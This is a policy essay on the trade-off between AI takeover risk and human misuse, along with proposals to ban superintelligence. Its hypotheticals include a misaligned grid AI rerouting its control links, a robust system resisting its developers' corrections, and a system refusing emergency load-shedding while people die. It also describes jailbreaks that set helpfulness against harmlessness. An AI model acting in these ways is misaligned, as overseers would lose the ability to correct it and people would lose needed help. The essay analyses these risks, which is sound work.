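Competition among AI systems would protect people better if the strongest systems reliably took their side. Developers usually aim for something simpler, a system that does what its designers or users want. Some of those people will be foolish or wicked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that work on preventing an AI takeover can therefore make human misuse of AI more likely. The two philosophers write about AGI, but they define it as AI superior to people in virtually all cognitive capacities, which is close to superintelligence. Their argument has four premises:

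1. A misaligned AGI may disempower humanity, because power would help with most goals and the system would be able to take it.
2. An aligned AGI uses the same enormous abilities to do what some person or group wants.
3. Some of these people will have malicious or thoughtless aims, so an aligned AGI may also cause a catastrophe.
4. The methods that developers use to align AI give people finer control over it, so they tend to reduce the danger of takeover and increase the danger of misuse.

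They defend the premise about misaligned AGI partly with a comparison that doesn't rely on instrumental convergence. If superintelligent aliens were on their way to Earth, we would be alarmed even if every theory about their intentions were flawed. People need very specific conditions to flourish, and most goals that ignore people would disturb those conditions. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, who can shape and test their systems but couldn't do that with aliens. It fits better if training has failed without anyone noticing.

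The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that a completely aligned AGI would, by definition, try to do whatever its operators want, so it would help them dominate everyone else if they asked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that this depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system aligned only with an interior ministry would give no weight to anyone outside it, but if a system were aligned with every being whose interests matter morally, there would be no outsiders for it to harm on the others' behalf.

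It also matters whether the system's goals change when people's do. Under *static* alignment, its goals match theirs now but may not later, while under *dynamic* alignment, its goals change as theirs do. If the interior minister was decent when he took office but has since become a tyrant, a dynamically aligned system would help him cut off power to opposition districts, while a statically aligned one would keep supplying it. But people's wishes also change for good reasons, and a statically aligned system would then gradually become misaligned.

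Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment probably increases misuse in practice because of the methods developers use, but they reject the idea that it must.

### Which methods increase the danger of misuse

The most common methods train a system on feedback. People compare the system's answers, and developers adjust it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. In a variant called constitutional AI, another AI system gives the feedback, guided by written principles. Both methods aim to make AI helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a dangerous answer more useful to the person who asked for it. Training for harmlessness works against this, but a small amount of further training can undo its effect. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* acknowledges that the method makes harmful systems easier to train.

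Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have a similar worry about *representation engineering*, in which researchers find the internal patterns that correspond to a trait such as honesty and strengthen them. The same technique can make a system more dishonest. For now, it requires access to a model's internal workings, so it is mostly available to developers, people who have stolen a model, and anyone with a model whose weights are public. *Corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct or replace it, may be the clearest example of this trade-off. It would have prevented the grid system from rerouting its control links, but anybody who gained the authority to correct the system could also give it terrible goals.

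They are more hopeful about robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations or when someone tries to trick it. A robust system is harder to manipulate into helping with a crime, and the research doesn't directly give anyone new ways to steer such a system. But a robust system with bad goals would pursue those robustly too. AI control methods, which limit and monitor a system in case it is misaligned, could also reveal misuse if they recorded who was using the system and how.

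But they place most of their confidence in governance. Independent safety assessments, legal liability, checks on customers and less competitive pressure could all reduce both misuse and takeover. Nobody has shown that such measures would be enough, but a law that makes a company liable for both kinds of harm doesn't help anybody control an AI for harmful ends.

Their case against feedback training depends on comparing it with no alignment at all. They argue that an unaligned system would be too unpredictable to carry out anyone's plans, which would make catastrophic misuse extremely hard. But companies will train any system they release to be useful, so the practical choice is how much effort they also put into refusals and other safeguards.

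Alignment can be worthwhile even if it increases misuse. Let m be the probability that a powerful system is misaligned, t the probability of catastrophe if it is, and u the probability of catastrophe if it obeys its users. The total risk is

m × t + (1 − m) × u

Suppose alignment research reduces m from 50% to 10%, and t is 30%. If u is 5%, the total falls from

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

to

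0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075

or from 17.5% to 7.5%. If u is 40%, the same success raises the total from 35% to 39%. In this simple model, alignment helps exactly when an obedient system is less dangerous than a misaligned one.

People also have more influence over the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that misuse depends on who has access to the AI, what they want and who is watching them, all of which societies can change. Societies could do little about a superintelligence that had already escaped human control and wanted to disempower them. This is a good reason to keep working on alignment, provided that governments also work to reduce misuse.

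### Nine combinations of system and user

The table shows what could happen when systems that follow their users, follow built-in values or are misaligned meet three kinds of user.

| System | Careful user | Careless user | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its user | Least dangerous, though many careful users together could still delegate too much | Can end in catastrophe, because it carries out a bad instruction quickly and completely | Can end in catastrophe, because it never refuses |
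| Follows built-in values | Safe if the values are good, but can end in catastrophe if they are bad and the user can't correct them | Prevents most mistakes, but can end in catastrophe if its values don't recognise one | Refuses if the values are good, but can end in catastrophe if the user can change them |
| Misaligned | Can end in catastrophe, because careful tests may not reveal the wrong goal | Can end in catastrophe more easily, because the user gives it too much access | Can end in catastrophe, though perhaps not the one the user planned |

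If the grid's system obeys its user, almost everything depends on who gives the orders. A careful director uses it to keep the power on, a careless one orders it to prevent overloads at any cost, and the minister uses it against his opponents. If the system is misaligned, the user's intentions matter much less, although a careful director might limit the damage by denying it access to the control links. If the system follows built-in values, the most important person may be whoever chose those values, who doesn't appear in the table.

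Real systems won't fit neatly into these rows. A partly aligned system might obey the minister's order to black out a region and then ignore his order to restore the power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that in this way partial alignment could increase misuse without doing much to prevent a takeover.

### Systems that refuse harmful orders

An AI that refused to black out opposition districts would restore some of the protection that human engineers provide. But current refusals are unreliable. Users often get around them by setting the AI's goal of being helpful against its goal of being harmless, for example by presenting a dangerous request as one a helpful assistant should answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no general solution yet, because there are so many ways to phrase a request.

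A more capable system with its own goals might resist misuse much better than an obedient one. A murderer would struggle to trick a system that was determined not to help him and understood people better than he did. But a system that keeps its goals stable to resist criminals may also resist its developers if they find a mistake in those goals and try to correct it.

An AI can refuse an order without resisting replacement. The grid's system could decline to cut the power and still let the ministry shut it down. This would avoid the worst danger of a disobedient machine, but the minister could then install one that obeyed. His power would be limited only if he couldn't replace the system by himself. For instance, a law could require a court or an independent regulator to agree before anyone changed what the system was willing to do.

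Even then, some refusals would be mistakes. In a severe winter storm, engineers may have to cut power to one district to keep the whole grid from collapsing. A system trained never to cut off homes might refuse, and people could die while the engineers argued with it. Emergency powers to overrule the system would solve this problem, but a minister planning a coup could declare an emergency in order to use them.

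### Systems trained on values

Developers could instead train a system to care about people's welfare and rights, and to treat instructions as only one consideration. It might then notice that the careless director wants warm homes as well as safe power lines, and it would have its own reason to reject the minister's order. If its values gave weight to everybody, it would not ignore the interests of outsiders.

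But somebody has to write the values down or choose the examples that teach them, and few people would notice a small change. Companies and governments have an incentive to favour their own interests, and companies may also favour paying users over the people those users affect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want companies to disclose enough about their training for outsiders to judge how they balance these interests. That would make open favouritism harder, but published principles wouldn't reveal the kind of secret loyalty that might enable a coup.

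Even honest people could choose bad values for an AI. A powerful system trained in 1750 on the values of most European lawmakers would have defended slavery, and if it was robust enough, later generations might not have been able to change its values. Allowing people to revise the values avoids this, but it gives anyone seeking power a reason to take control of the revision process. The political problem is then how to let people change fundamental rules without letting whoever is in power change them alone. Constitutions have tried to do this for centuries, with mixed success, but they have not had to constrain a system that could outwit the judges who enforce them.

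### Vetted users and open weights

The leading companies now reserve some abilities for users they have checked, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company gives the model's full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers.

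Such limits can reduce the danger even without good background checks. If one person in 100,000 wanted to commit mass murder, a model with 100 million users would be available to about 1,000 of them. Among 10,000 people chosen at random, the expected number would be

10,000 / 100,000 = 0.1

so there would probably be none. But murderers would apply on purpose. If all 1,000 applied and the checks caught 99% of them, ten would get in. Companies can therefore gain most by giving access to organisations they approach themselves and by watching what approved users do.

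Vetting also gives a company the power to decide whose computers get the best protection. It might help a friendly government and make a hospital abroad wait, or give a politician's allies abilities that his opponents can't get. And the people who control the model don't have to pass their own checks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore want safety tests to cover misuse by designers and thieves as well as ordinary users. An independent body could decide who gets access, but it would then hold some of the power the company gave up.

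Open-weight models, whose weights are public, make these restrictions temporary, because anyone with suitable computers can remove their refusals. According to Xiaomi, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 in September 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability. Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 that month.

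The difference in scores doesn't show how many months the open models lag behind the closed ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that if the United States stopped its own development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. If the lag for a dangerous ability is similar, restricting a closed model gives defenders about half a year to prepare. Half a year is useful for repairing a web browser but much too short for repairing the old software in water and power systems.

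Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see both benefits and dangers in publishing powerful models. The balance probably changes as models improve. The independent safety research that open models allow is worth a great deal when the worst misuse is fraud, and much less when a single user could start a pandemic.

### Not building superintelligence

The 2025 petition to ban superintelligence offers a way to avoid choosing between an obedient superintelligence and a disobedient one. The proposed ban is conditional rather than permanent. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the petition's supporters, and the Future of Life Institute has collected more than 71,000 signatures.

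MIRI also wants a worldwide halt, but it doesn't think people currently face a trade-off between takeover and misuse. It thinks nobody, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, could control a superintelligence built with today's methods, so every such system would fall into the bottom row of the table. As a first step, MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch", meaning the inspections, records and chain of command needed to shut down advanced AI projects quickly.

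Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty that shows what a halt might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. People could keep using existing models. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 was a leading AI chip in 2023, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

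If each chip managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the prohibited level in

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years. That seems a reasonable safety margin, but better methods would erode it. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After three more years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in less than a month. The treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable, which its authors admit is normally a bad idea. They argue that otherwise governments might eventually have to monitor home computers.

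The threshold is easy to measure but crude. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted amount of computing, and nobody considers it a superintelligence. Laws that ban superintelligence by name are harder to apply. Bloomington, Indiana, passed one in November 2026, but the councilman who wrote it says it isn't yet enforceable because experts disagree about the threshold for superintelligence, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Fred Cate, a law professor in Bloomington, compares the ban to a rule against drugs that are "too strong". The councilman hopes that hundreds of cities will copy the ban and force national lawmakers to act.

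Bills in the United States and Britain would go further, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new government department had set safety rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill's definition of superintelligence also covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity or take away human control, and that people who recklessly break the law could face 20 years in prison. The bill has not left committee, and Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

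A halt wouldn't remove the danger from systems that already exist. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before anyone trained a model that was dangerous merely to run, because otherwise governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. By Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5 already has dangerous biological and chemical abilities, so even if a halt began now, models would still need to refuse harmful requests, and developers would still need to limit access to them and protect their weights.

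### Who would enforce a ban

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because the abilities that alarm safety researchers, such as hacking, are the ones armies want. They call a treaty without a way to check compliance "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. They expect countries to break even a better treaty unless those countries fear the use of force.

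The draft treaty partly addresses this. Big data centres are hard to hide, as Katzke and Futerman pointed out, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. Inspectors could interview those people and protect whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that safeguards should make secret violations take more than 100 times as long, so a three-month training run would take more than 25 years. Checking research is harder, since a new idea needs no data centre until someone tests it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might check research, but leaves open which research to forbid.

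Detecting a violation doesn't stop it, and the 2025 study of verification excludes enforcement. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, countries would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could disrupt a dangerous project if these failed. This is closer to Hendrycks and colleagues' position than either group's language suggests, because both would ultimately rely on the threat of sabotage. The treaty would at least give countries inspections and agreed rules before anyone attacked a data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist.

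Enforcement could also be abused. A government that tracks every AI chip and questions researchers about their work could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present path is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest keeping the legal powers narrow and having several countries oversee enforcement. Their comparison assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts. If MIRI is right, the better argument for the surveillance is that the alternative is extinction.

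In an essay on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He believes developers can build AI safely, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He proposes independent tests, a government power to block unsafe models, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Critics replied that nobody knows how to test reliably for future dangers, so official approval might only make a dangerous model look safe. The plan could also let rivals catch up, since two 90-day delays would use up the American lead if that lead is about six months and Chinese companies don't wait.

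Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that governments could agree to ban superintelligence because none of them gains from a technology that no one can control. He wants Britain to prohibit it first and then build a coalition. His argument is strong as long as governments believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. If alignment research convinced them that it would obey its owners, each would have a reason to want it, and a ban would become harder to maintain just as the danger of misuse grew.
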